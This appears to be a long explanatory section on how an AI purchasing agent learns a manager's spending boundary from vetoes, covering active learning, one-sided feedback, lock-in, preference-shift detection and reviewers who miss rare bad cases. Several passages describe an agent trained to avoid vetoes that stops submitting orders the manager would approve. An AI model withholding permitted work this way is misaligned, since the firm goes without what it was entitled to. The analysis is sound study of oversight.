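Researchers use the word "disagreement" for several different things. *Active learning for data streams*, a survey by Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), groups together methods for finding disagreement among models or among experts. For a system that learns from vetoes, disagreement among models, disagreement among experts, and disagreement between the system and its reviewer have to be treated separately.

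The most important disagreement data here are records of cases where the reviewer's verdict differed from the proposer's prediction. If the agent expected the manager to accept a $7,000 printer and she vetoed it, the record shows that the agent misjudged what she would accept. The agent can collect such a record only by submitting the order.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) addresses this problem in a system that labels the words in a text. The system can get labels from a cheap but unreliable source, such as a dictionary, or from an expensive expert. It learns to predict when the expert would disagree with the cheap source, and consults the expert mainly in those cases. If it wrongly predicts agreement and doesn't ask, the error goes undetected, so it sometimes consults the expert even when it predicts agreement. On three labelling tasks,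 this method needed fewer expert labels than asking about every word, with similar or better accuracy. The expert was simulated, so the experiments didn't measure the expense or fatigue of questioning a person.

Models can also disagree with one another before anyone has given a verdict. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train several models on the same data, then ask about the case on which the models' predictions differ most. The firm might train five models on the manager's past verdicts. If three predict that she would accept a $9,000 order and two predict a veto, her answer will show which models are wrong. In the simple problems that Seung and colleagues analyse, each question chosen this way keeps providing a useful amount of information, while the information from each random example falls towards zero.

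Comparing the predictions of a committee's models cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If the manager lowered her limit last week, five models trained on last year's verdicts may all predict that she will accept an $8,000 order that she would now reject. Only a new verdict can reveal the error.

Two reviewers may disagree because they want different things or because one is less consistent. The review of learning from human feedback describes models that give each reviewer a separate measure of consistency. In the purchasing example, suppose the assistant shares the manager's $10,000 boundary but has an s of $2,000 instead of $1,000. The agent then needs 1,600 of the assistant's verdicts at the boundary to learn as much as it would from 400 of the manager's. But if the assistant's own limit is $6,000, no number of his verdicts will show the agent where the manager's limit is. *Dual Active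 Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes choosing the question and the person together to get the most information from each answer.

Some developers use a language model as the reviewer. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that errors that cancel out over an ordinary sample may no longer do so when the learner chooses its own questions. For example, a model standing in for the manager might be too strict about laboratory orders and too lenient about furniture. These errors could cancel out over the usual mix of orders, but if the agent mostly asks about laboratory orders because it is uncertain about them, it will learn a limit that is too low.

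### Finding a limit by halving

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which cases people label. Its advantage is clearest when there is a single limit to learn. Suppose the manager's limit is between $0 and $20,000, she applies it with perfect consistency, and the agent needs to know it to the nearest $200. There are 100 possible answers.

The agent first asks about $10,000. If she refuses, it asks about $5,000; if she accepts, it asks about $15,000. Each answer removes half of the remaining possibilities, so seven questions are enough (2⁷ = 128). This method is called binary search. An agent that received her verdicts on randomly chosen amounts would need on the order of 100. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) use the same threshold problem to show how much a learner can gain by choosing its questions.

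The general version of this idea uses a region of disagreement, which is every case where the remaining candidate rules give different answers. If the manager has accepted $8,000 and refused $12,000, the region lies between those amounts, so a verdict on a $5,000 order eliminates no candidates. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves that, without noise, the number of labels needed can grow only with the logarithm of the precision required, if the region shrinks quickly enough as the candidates improve.

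Picking any case in the region isn't always enough. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) constructs a problem on which every algorithm that picks at random from the region performs badly. For the manager's limit, an $8,100 order is inside the region but will probably exclude only $100 of it, whereas a $10,000 order always excludes half.

The gap between seven questions and the 400 in the earlier table comes mostly from noise. Near the boundary, an inconsistent manager's answers are almost coin tosses, so the agent has to average many of them. Noisy answers can also make binary search go badly wrong, since one mistaken veto at the start sends all later questions to the wrong half.

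Binary search also conflicts with training that penalizes vetoes, because each question in the search is as likely to be refused as accepted. Under the reward that gave the agent a 95% threshold, an accepted order earned 0.05 and a vetoed one −0.95. Each question therefore has an expected reward of −0.45, so seven of them lose as much reward as 63 accepted orders gain. If training scores every order separately, the agent will learn not to search, although a few weeks of better orders might make up for the loss.

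The conflict is smaller when a question is separate from an action. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took a person less than an hour to give. For each judgement, the person watched two short clips and chose the better one. As the robot improved, the system kept asking about the pairs it was most uncertain about. It lost nothing whichever clip the person chose, and a bad backflip in a simulation did no damage.

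### Near misses and stated reasons

Real boundaries have more than one dimension. If the manager vetoes a $14,000 microscope from a new supplier with a four-month delivery time, the agent doesn't know whether she objected to the price, the supplier, the delivery time, or some combination of them, which makes seven possible explanations.

A veto is easier to interpret when the rejected order differs in only one respect from an order she accepted. Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, called such a case a near miss. In *Lecture 15*, he explains how his program learned to recognize an arch made of toy blocks from examples and near misses. Two upright blocks with a third across the top make an arch, but not if the uprights touch. Because that is the only difference, the program can add the rule that the uprights must stand apart. In Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example*,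 the procedure is to start with one example, widen the definition to cover other examples, then narrow it to exclude the near misses.

For the purchasing agent, a near miss would be an order for the same microscope at the same price and delivery time, but from a supplier the manager has never used. If she accepted the original order and vetoes this one, the supplier is the likely reason. The agent can't identify the reason from a veto of an absurd order, because such an order differs from acceptable ones in too many ways.

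Winston's program had a teacher who chose its examples, whereas the manager sees whatever the agent drafts. *Concept Learning*, an analysis by researchers in Edinburgh and Bonn, interprets his program as an attempt at a more general strategy. With that strategy, the sequence of examples doesn't affect the final result, but a learner that sees all the positive examples before the negative ones never has to backtrack. An agent that has collected many approvals and few vetoes has seen them in roughly that sequence, but it lacks vetoes of orders that differ from the approved ones in a single respect.

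The manager can make up for this by giving a reason. If eight reasons for a veto are equally likely, naming the right one provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits on top of the veto. If she states her spending limit on the 100-step scale, she provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits at once, as much as the whole binary search. A reason can also show whether she vetoed the order because of a fault in it or because of a passing preference. That would have helped with the customer-support assistant described earlier, whose operators often rejected actions for personal reasons.

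People can also point out errors in cases the system never submitted. Beygelzimer and colleagues study a learner that can ask a person to search for an example that all its current candidate rules get wrong. They describe an editor who watches the output of a hate-speech filter and finds a clear case that it missed. Such examples help most when acceptable cases are rare. Suppose a manager will accept delivery of a machine only on a few consecutive days of the year. The agent might guess about a hundred dates before finding an acceptable one, but if she names a single good date, it can find both ends of the acceptable period by binary search.

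In their mathematical model, a search of this kind shrinks the region of disagreement at least as much as an ordinary label does. The manager, for example, might tell the agent that it should have ordered a $9,500 machine last month, which no veto could have revealed. But the model assumes that the person's answers are correct. A manager may give the first reason that comes to mind, and Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample can mislead, or reveal nothing about other cases if it lies right at the boundary.

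### How long an old veto stays useful

The calculations so far assume that the boundary stays fixed while the agent collects verdicts. At a 3% veto rate, the agent needed 16 months to locate the boundary, and the manager's budget may well change in that time.

Suppose the agent has 400 verdicts on orders at last year's boundary, which let it estimate her limit with a standard error of $100. If her limit typically moves by about $1,000 in a year, the old estimate's error today is √(100² + 1,000²), or about $1,005. Roughly four new verdicts at the boundary would be as precise. If the limit typically moves by only $50, the combined error is $112, and matching the old estimate would take about 320 new verdicts. The value of old disagreement data therefore depends much more on how far the boundary has moved than on how many verdicts the agent has stored.

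A shift in the manager's limit also changes which orders are informative. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that methods designed for stable data can perform poorly when the data drift, because a case may become more or less informative or the model may need to be replaced. At her original limit of $10,000, the manager vetoes an $8,000 order 12% of the time. If a budget cut lowered her limit to $7,000, she would veto the order 73% of the time, and her verdict would carry almost twice as much information about the limit. If her limit rose to $15,000, her verdict would carry less than a hundredth as much information as it did at $10,000.

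Some old vetoes stay informative longer than others. After a budget cut, an old veto of an $11,000 order is less useful as evidence of the exact limit, but the manager probably still wants a second quotation for machinery. If she gave reasons for her vetoes, the agent can discard the ones that depended on last year's budget and keep the rest, whereas without reasons it can only guess which ones still apply.

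The agent could also give older verdicts less weight, or forget them after a fixed time. With a 3% veto rate, though, a memory of the last 100 orders contains only about three vetoes. If the agent forgets too quickly, it loses most of its evidence about what the manager refuses, and she has to veto the same mistakes again.

Outdated vetoes are also harder to correct than outdated approvals, because they stop the agent from submitting the orders that would show the change.

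## False beliefs and preference shifts that cause no veto

The third premise is that some false beliefs about the boundary and some preference shifts never cause a veto. The easiest first test uses a manager whose wishes stay fixed, because any lasting error must then come from what the agent chooses to submit.

### Apple tasting

A person sorting apples, some of which are rotten inside, learns whether an apple is good only if he tastes it, so he never finds out how many good apples he discarded. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long used this problem to study one-sided feedback, in which a learner sees the right answer only after one of its two possible choices. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give two practical cases in *Apple Tasting*. Users often don't check the emails that a filter marks as spam, so the filter gets no correction when it hides a good one. And if a court keeps a prisoner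 in custody because a model predicts another crime, nobody finds out whether he would have committed it.

For the purchasing agent, submitting an order is the equivalent of tasting an apple. Approvals and vetoes both label the orders it submits, and the feedback is "one-sided" because the orders it never submits stay unlabelled. The apple taster has to bite into a rotten apple to find out that it is bad, but a veto stops a bad order before the firm pays for it, so the manager loses only some reading time.

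Helmbold, Littlestone and Long measured the harm by counting two kinds of mistake: submitting an order the manager would refuse, and holding back one she would accept. Take a learner that sees the right answer every time and makes at most M₊ wrong submissions and M₋ wrong omissions. They showed how to convert it into a learner with one-sided feedback that makes, on average over T requests, at most

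M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes. If M₊ is 5 and M₋ is 1, the original learner makes at most 6 mistakes, however many requests arrive. After 10,000 requests, the limit for the converted learner is 205. Wrong omissions account for nearly all of the increase, because the learner gets no correction after making one.

The harm also depends on whether the manager would accept most orders or few. Suppose there are unlimited suppliers and she refuses exactly one. The agent can use any supplier until it gets a veto and then switch, so it makes at most one mistake. If she instead accepts exactly one supplier, a learner with full feedback still makes at most one mistake, but Raman and colleagues show that with one-sided feedback the number of mistakes grows in proportion to √T. An agent that submits nothing gets no vetoes, but it never finds the supplier she would have accepted.

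In these results, someone other than the learner decides which case comes next, but the purchasing agent often decides what to draft. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) covers a setting closer to the agent's. The learner chooses which apple to try next, like a company that decides whom to interview as it learns which features of an application matter.

This freedom helps a great deal with a spending limit. If the manager is perfectly consistent, the agent can submit a batch of requests from the cheapest upwards and stop at the first veto. It then knows her verdict on every request after only one mistake. This freedom helps much less when only one supplier is acceptable. Devale and colleagues prove a classification under which the number of mistakes in that case can still grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

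### Sellers who stop learning

These learners are designed to make few mistakes in the worst case. A purchasing agent designed to do well on average may have good reason to stop learning earlier, as economists found for sellers who don't know how demand depends on price.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated such a seller as a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each price is a machine, and the seller learns about a price only by charging it. He found that the seller may settle permanently on the worse price. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, found that this can also happen when the seller can charge any price in a range.

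Rothschild's result applies even to a seller who plans optimally for the whole future, although Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, attributes it to a myopic seller, who considers only the next sale. Each experiment costs money now, and after enough bad luck the likely benefit no longer covers the cost. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) explains that this may still trouble the seller because the policy is optimal on average over all the markets he might have faced, but he faces only one, where he may be charging the wrong price permanently.

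A seller can also hold a false belief that his sales confirm every day. Suppose he thinks that a share 1 − 0.05p of customers will buy at a price of p dollars. His best price is then $10, which earns him $5 per customer. In fact the share is 0.7 − 0.02p, so he would earn $6.13 per customer if he charged $17.50. At $10, both formulas predict that half the customers will buy, and half of them do. According to Rawat, a seller learns nothing from some profitable prices because demand curves cross in this way.

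The purchasing agent met the same difficulty when it submitted only $6,520 orders, whose veto rate fitted several different limits.

### How one veto can end the learning

A small example shows how an agent becomes locked in. The manager accepts every small order, and each is worth 1 to the firm. A large order is worth 3 if she accepts it and −1 if she vetoes it. The agent knows that she is either lenient, accepting 80% of large orders, or strict, accepting 20%. The average value of a large order is

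- 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 if she is lenient
- 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 if she is strict.

The agent starts out 60% sure that she is lenient. It submits a large order because it expects the order to be worth 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.24, which is more than 1.

If she vetoes it, the odds that she is lenient fall from 1.5 to 0.375, a probability of 27%, because a strict manager is four times as likely to veto it as a lenient one. The expected value of a large order is then 0.45, so an agent that maximizes immediate value returns to small orders. Both types of manager accept all small orders, so nothing afterwards can change the agent's belief.

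An early acceptance gives the agent some protection. It raises the odds to 6, and a veto after that only brings them back to 1.5. The agent therefore stops when vetoes of large orders first outnumber acceptances by one. Let q be the chance that this ever happens with a lenient manager. She vetoes the first large order with probability 0.2. Otherwise the count has to fall by one twice, so

q = 0.2 + 0.8q²,

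which gives q = 1/4. In a quarter of the cases where large orders are worth 2.2 on average, the agent locks itself out of them permanently and earns 1 each time instead.

With a strict manager, the agent always stops placing large orders eventually, usually after one or two, and it is right to stop. Once an agent has stopped, its firm's record shows a long series of small orders without a veto, whether the manager is strict or lenient. Of all the agents that stop, 27% have a lenient manager, which is exactly the probability they assign to having one. They have made no error in calculation, but they lack the verdicts on large orders that would show which kind of manager they have.

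An agent that plans ahead does better. Suppose it values each future order 1% less than the one before, and it tries large orders again until the new attempt has produced one more veto than acceptances. With a strict manager, it loses 1.2 per order, but the attempt is short, equivalent to about 1.65 orders after discounting. With a lenient manager, it gains 1.2 per order, and the attempt is equivalent to about 75 orders. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as the odds that the manager is lenient are better than 1.65 to 75, or about 1 to 46.

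Each time vetoes gain one on acceptances, the odds that the manager is lenient fall by three quarters. The agent continues when vetoes lead by three, at odds of 1 to 43, and stops when they lead by four, at odds of 1 to 171. A lenient manager's vetoes reach a lead of four with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. Foresight therefore reduces the chance of permanent lock-in from 25% to 0.4% but, as Rothschild found for sellers, does not eliminate it.

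### How lasting the lock-in is

In *Learning to bid and bundle*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated an online florist that pays for advertisements beside search results. The florist decides how much to bid for a click in each of a season's many periods. If it bids nothing, some customers still find it through unpaid results, but it gets no data on how people respond to its advertisements.

In one test, the florist initially assigned only a 2% probability to customers responding well to its bids. A planner that acted on its best estimate never bid, and each season it earned less than half of what a fully informed seller would have earned. An agent that sometimes acted on less likely beliefs made its first bid after about three seasons on average.

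The same study also suggests that lock-in does not happen everywhere. In a strong market, the planner that trusted its best estimates earned only $11 less over 500 seasons than a fully informed seller, while the agent that experimented earned $25 less. The planner's normal decisions already produced the data it needed, so experiments were an unnecessary expense. Rawat reports a similar general result, that a seller can always charge the price that looks best and still learn quickly if every price he might charge is informative about demand.

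Ordinary business may help the purchasing agent in the same way. If a boiler breaks and the only replacement costs $12,000, the agent has to submit that order whatever it believes about the manager's limit. In the logistic model of the manager, even a small order gives the agent a little information, so the lock-in is not strictly permanent. But when vetoes are very rare, learning from such orders takes so long that the difference hardly matters for one manager. Permanent lock-in requires orders that would get the same verdict under every belief the agent considers possible, as the small orders in the example would.

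A false belief can also begin with a veto that the agent misreads. Some customers in Mohammadi's simulation don't buy because they are waiting for a better discount. The florist's records list them as lost sales, and when waiting is frequent, the agent comes to believe the market is weaker than it is. Similarly, a manager may veto a $9,000 machine in March because next year's budget opens in April. If the agent records only that she refused $9,000, it may conclude that her limit is below that amount and stop submitting such orders, so it won't learn that she would have approved the machine three weeks later.

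### When the boundary moves

Preference shifts add errors that did not exist when the agent learned the boundary. Suppose the manager is perfectly consistent, her limit is $10,000, and the agent submits orders of up to $8,000, leaving a margin of $2,000. The table shows how five kinds of change affect her verdicts on the agent's usual orders.

| Change | Example | Verdicts on the agent's usual orders |
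|---|---|---|
| Tightening beyond the margin | Her limit falls to $7,000 | She vetoes orders above $7,000 |
| Tightening within the margin | Her limit falls to $9,000 | No change |
| Loosening | Her limit rises to $15,000 | No change |
| New ranking of acceptable options | She now prefers a local supplier but still accepts the old one | No change |
| New kind of proposal | The firm can now lease machines | No change, and no verdict on leases until the agent submits one |

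The agent corrects its false belief only when the manager's preferences tighten beyond the margin, because it then sees vetoes where it expected approvals. Without those vetoes, this is the shift that would lead the agent to do what the manager no longer wants, so vetoes reveal the most harmful shift in the table. This is a serious objection to treating silent shifts as a general failure of control.

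If she lowers her limit but stays within the agent's margin, this does no harm at first, because she still accepts everything the agent submits. But the agent now believes its margin is $2,000 when it is only $1,000. If it later submits a $9,500 order, she will veto it. If it never does, but she lowers her limit by another $1,500, to $7,500, vetoes will follow. The agent may then assume that the whole change was recent and look for its cause in the wrong month.

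If the manager's limit rises but the agent keeps to the old one, the firm misses orders it could have placed. Staff might notice that they still use an old machine, but the agent can't learn of the higher limit from the manager's decisions on smaller orders. If it submitted one $12,000 order, it would learn of the change as soon as she approved it.

A new ranking is harder to discover. In the acceptance formula of Zhu and colleagues, the chance of approval depends on how much the manager gains compared with the present state, not compared with the best order the agent could have drafted. If the local supplier improves and the old one stays the same, her chance of approving an order from the old one doesn't change. The firm then loses the difference in value on every order from the old supplier. Submitting an order from the local supplier doesn't help much either, because she would have accepted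 that before the shift too. Approvals of both show that both are acceptable, but not which she would choose.

When an agent meets a new kind of proposal, what it learns depends on how it extends its old beliefs. Suppose it can lease a machine for $24,000 over three years. If it compares the total with the manager's $10,000 limit, it holds the lease back and gets no verdict. The manager may think of the lease as $667 a month and be glad to approve it. An agent that compared the monthly payment with her limit would submit the lease and find out. It would also submit a lease for $9,000 a month, and her veto would correct it. As in apple tasting, the agent gets corrected only when it is too optimistic about a new kind of proposal.

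### How long a shift takes to notice

A real manager is inconsistent, so even shifts within the margin slightly change how often she vetoes. If her limit falls a little, she vetoes the agent's usual orders slightly more often. An agent that watches its veto rate will eventually notice, but this may take a long time.

Suppose the veto rate rises from p to q. The agent can compare how probable each verdict is under the new rate and under the old one, and add up the logarithms of these ratios. After the shift, the total grows on average by

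D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per order. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a measure of how easily data can distinguish one distribution from another. If the agent waits until the record is 1,000 times as probable under the new rate as under the old one, it needs about ln(1000)/D orders.

Suppose a manager vetoes 1% of an agent's orders, which are about $5,400 each. Her limit then falls by about $700, and she vetoes 2%. Each veto adds 0.69 to the running total and each approval subtracts 0.01, so the total grows by an average of only 0.0039 per order. Reaching the threshold of 6.91 therefore takes about 1,765 orders (6.91/0.0039), or 35 weeks at 50 orders a week. By then she has vetoed about 35 orders, compared with about 18 without the shift.

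If the agent had been submitting orders at her old limit of $10,000, the same $700 change would have raised the veto rate from 50% to 67%. The agent would have needed only about 119 orders, or less than two and a half weeks. The table gives the delay for larger changes and for changes in the other direction.

| Change in her limit | Delay with orders of about $5,400 (1% vetoed before) | Delay with orders of $10,000 (50% vetoed before) |
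|---|---|---|
| Falls by about $700 | 1,765 orders | 119 orders |
| Falls by $3,000 | 21 orders | 14 orders |
| Rises by about $700 | 4,400 orders | 119 orders |
| Rises by $3,000 | 860 orders | 14 orders |

When the agent's orders are at the limit, it detects a rise in the limit as quickly as a fall. When its orders are far below the limit, it detects a fall much sooner. A $3,000 fall raises the veto rate from 1% to 17%, which the agent detects within 21 orders, but a $3,000 rise only lowers the rate from 1%, and the agent needs about 860 orders to detect that.

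Even the largest loosening would not be much easier to detect than that. If the manager abolished her limit and approved everything, each approval would add only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, to the total, so the agent would need 687 orders to detect the change. With an initial veto rate of 0.1%, it would need about 6,900 orders, which would take more than two and a half years.

These delays are approximate averages, and they favour the agent because they assume that it knows the old veto rate exactly and knows which new rate to look for. They also assume that her limit changes only once, although a budget can change twice in 35 weeks. The agent could react sooner by requiring less evidence. If it accepted a ratio of 20 instead of 1,000, it would notice the rise from 1% to 2% after about 765 orders, but it would also raise more false alarms.

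Slow detection matters less when the shift is small. If a manager goes from vetoing one order in 100 to vetoing two, the agent's ignorance has hardly hurt her. The long delays in detecting loosened preferences do more harm, because the firm may meanwhile go without equipment that she would have approved.

### One mistake per shift

Liang and colleagues offer a much more hopeful result, proving that an assistant can adapt to every preference shift after a single mistake. When a request is ambiguous and the assistant's notes don't settle the matter, their system, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), asks the user a question before acting. It then acts on the request, the answer and any notes it has found. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and the system rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one. If the user gives no correction, or only thanks it, the notes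 don't change.

In one of their examples, a user named Kate says she likes Coke. The next day the assistant brings her Coke again, but she is sleepy, and when she is sleepy she prefers tea. The assistant is wrong because its note left out the circumstances, not because her preferences changed. On the third day she is sleepy again and it brings tea, but by now she prefers coffee. Each time the assistant has a note that seems to answer the question, so it doesn't ask, and only Kate's complaint reveals the error.

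Proposition 1 in their paper concerns requests of this kind, where the assistant sees nothing to ask about. Suppose there are T requests and the user's preferences change at most K times, with K at least 1. An assistant that ignores corrections it receives after acting can make a number of mistakes proportional to T, while one that updates its notes at the first error after each change makes at most K mistakes.

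The proof of the first half uses a single change at an unknown time. Of the two possible actions, A is correct until the change and B is correct from then on. The change is equally likely to come at any of the T requests. The requests look the same whenever it comes, so without corrections the assistant's choices cannot depend on its timing.

At request t, the change has already happened with probability t/T, so the assistant is wrong with probability t/T if it chooses A and 1 − t/T if it chooses B. Its best strategy is to choose A for the first half of the requests and B for the second. This still leads to about T/4 mistakes on average, or 250 in 1,000 requests.

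The second half is simpler. The assistant makes one mistake per change. After a change, it keeps choosing A until it makes an error. The user then identifies B as the right choice, and the assistant updates its notes and is right until the next change.

This guarantee assumes that the user objects whenever the action is not the best one, and that the objection contains enough information to identify the right action. "Actually, I like Sprite most now" meets both conditions. A user who can only veto may not object to every action that falls short of the best, and a veto alone may not identify the right action.

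The agent learns from a veto that an order is unacceptable, but not which order would have been right. If the manager switches from one of six equally plausible suppliers to another, the agent may need as many as five vetoes to find the new one, including the veto that revealed the change. The bound then rises from one mistake per shift to five, but the number of mistakes still doesn't grow with the number of orders, so the agent does adapt.

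The other gap is more serious because the manager vetoes only unacceptable orders and approves those that are second best. Suppose A is the old supplier and B the local one, and at some point she starts to prefer B but still accepts both. She approves every order before and after the change, so the agent can't learn from her verdicts when her preference changed. The proof for the assistant that gets no corrections therefore applies here too. The agent chooses the wrong supplier about 250 times in 1,000 orders, even if it experiments with both.

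The agent has a better chance of detecting that her preferences have loosened. If A is a small order that she always accepts, and B is a large one that she refuses before the change and accepts after it, her verdict on B shows whether the change has happened. The agent can adapt if it submits B from time to time. An assistant that updates only after errors would instead wait indefinitely for a veto of A.

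Liang and colleagues tested their system on two sets of tasks. In one, a household or office robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users. In the other, an assistant shopped online for 20 users and could decide to buy nothing. Language models played the robot's users and answered the shopping assistant's questions, while fixed rules judged the purchases. Each assistant learned a user's preferences with feedback, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences had changed, and took a second test. The table shows the share of tasks each assistant completed correctly in each test.

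| Assistant | Robot, before the shift | Robot, after the shift and relearning | Shopping, before the shift | Shopping, after the shift and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, the assistant that learned from corrections did as well after the shift as before it, while the one that could only ask beforehand fell below the assistant with no memory. Using GPT-4.1, a stronger language model, as the assistant raised most of the robot scores but didn't change this pattern.

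The recovery looks slightly less complete when compared with the assistant that had no memory. That assistant had nothing to relearn, yet its score in the robot tasks rose from 32.3% to 44.8%, so the second test was probably easier. The lead over it held by the assistant that learned from corrections shrank from 35.6 points to 23.5. In the shopping tasks, every assistant with a memory did much better after the shift than before it, but each had also had a second round of training by then, so those scores don't isolate how much the shift itself hurt performance.

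The shifts in these experiments were also easy to notice. Liang and colleagues reversed the reasoning behind each of the robot users' preferences, so someone who had wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. For the shoppers, they reshuffled which features each user preferred, tolerated or disliked. These changes made many old answers wrong, and the simulated user objected to each wrong answer. The shopping judge named only the feature that had disqualified a product, which is less help than the proposition assumes, but the assistants still adapted.

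The experiments therefore support the claim that corrections let an assistant recover from a preference shift when the user reports the resulting errors. They did not test users who say nothing about a tolerable result. Someone who now prefers coffee may drink the tea anyway, leaving the assistant's note about tea unchanged.

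## How rare vetoes change the reviewer

The calculations so far assume that the manager's verdicts are noisy, but that an $8,000 order has the same chance of a veto in December as in January unless her wishes have changed. If the fourth premise is right, this assumption is false, because a reviewer who rarely sees a bad proposal begins to judge differently. In laboratory studies, psychologists have found that people who rarely see bad cases sometimes become stricter and sometimes let more bad cases through.

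### Stricter verdicts

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), showed Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout, while for the others that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had not called blue at the start, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed. People widen a category as examples of it become rare, an effect Levari and colleagues call prevalence-induced concept change.

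They repeated the experiment with several changes, then with computer-generated faces that looked more or less threatening, and finally with research proposals.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, blue becomes rare | 21 | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Dots, with a warning that blue will become rare | 39 | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| Dots, no instruction to be consistent | 91 in four groups | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
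| Dots, instruction to be consistent | same 91 | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
| Dots, instruction and a cash prize for consistency | same 91 | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
| Dots, blue becomes rare suddenly | 37 | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| Dots, blue becomes common | 22 | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |
| Faces, threats become rare | 48 | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Research proposals, unethical ones become rare | 84 | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

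The effects are coefficients from logistic regressions that compare each group with one that saw a steady mix. A positive coefficient means the category widened over the session. The coefficients are not percentages, and they are comparable across the dot experiments but not between dots and faces. Neither a warning nor an instruction to be consistent prevented the change. A $10 prize for each of the five most consistent students reduced the change but did not eliminate it.

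The last experiment is the closest to a veto. The students played members of an ethics board reviewing studies on people, and each approved or rejected 240 short proposals. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. For one group, unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96 and about 4% of the last 72. That group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the beginning. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. Levari and colleagues describe the newly rejected proposals as "innocuous", but the increase they report was among proposals on which reasonable people might differ.

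Suppose the purchasing agent has learned to stop sending $12,000 orders. The largest orders the manager now sees are for $9,000, and she may begin to veto some of them, even though the firm's needs and budget haven't changed. The agent would treat the new vetoes as a tighter limit and stop sending $9,000 orders, leaving $8,000 orders as the largest she sees. This could repeat, shrinking the agent's range each time. Nobody has shown that this happens, since Levari and colleagues fixed the mix of cases in advance, so it did not respond to the verdicts. But if people react to an improving proposer as they did to the dots, some vetoes will return after training has removed them. That would count against the first premise as well as for the fourth.

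### Missed cases

Airport screeners and radiologists are subject to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in a jumble of overlapping pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

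Specialists at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the cases were cancers. Readers missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study.

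A reviewer's chance of catching a bad case may depend on how rare that kind of case is, not just on how rare bad cases are in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A manager who still vetoes the occasional overpriced machine might therefore overlook a duplicate invoice if the agent has not sent her one for a year.

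Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss more. She may have become worse at telling good orders from bad, or she may demand more evidence before she vetoes. If H is the share of bad orders she vetoes and F the share of good ones, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A manager who vetoes 84% of bad orders and 16% of good ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. If her criterion rises to 1 and her sensitivity stays the same, she can still tell bad orders from good ones as well as before, but she vetoes only 50% of the bad orders and 2% of the good ones.

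*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that nearly all of the effect is a shift in the criterion. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity was close to zero. The true average may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

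Haste causes some of the misses. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people who seldom saw a target answered faster, and they corrected many of their misses when given the chance. An approval gate could easily include an undo button, but later experiments with X-ray images of luggage found that the chance to correct an answer did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have also tried planting extra targets among the real cases, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as generally stubborn.

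### Why feedback changes the direction

Levari and Wolfe, whose experiments had found opposite effects, then worked on the problem together. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had 51 people judge the blue and purple dots twice, once learning after each answer whether it was right and once without this feedback. Each time, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after 200 dots, and nobody told the participants. They called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, and more when they didn't, as in the experiments of Levari and colleagues. In a pilot study, the shift was 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 without.

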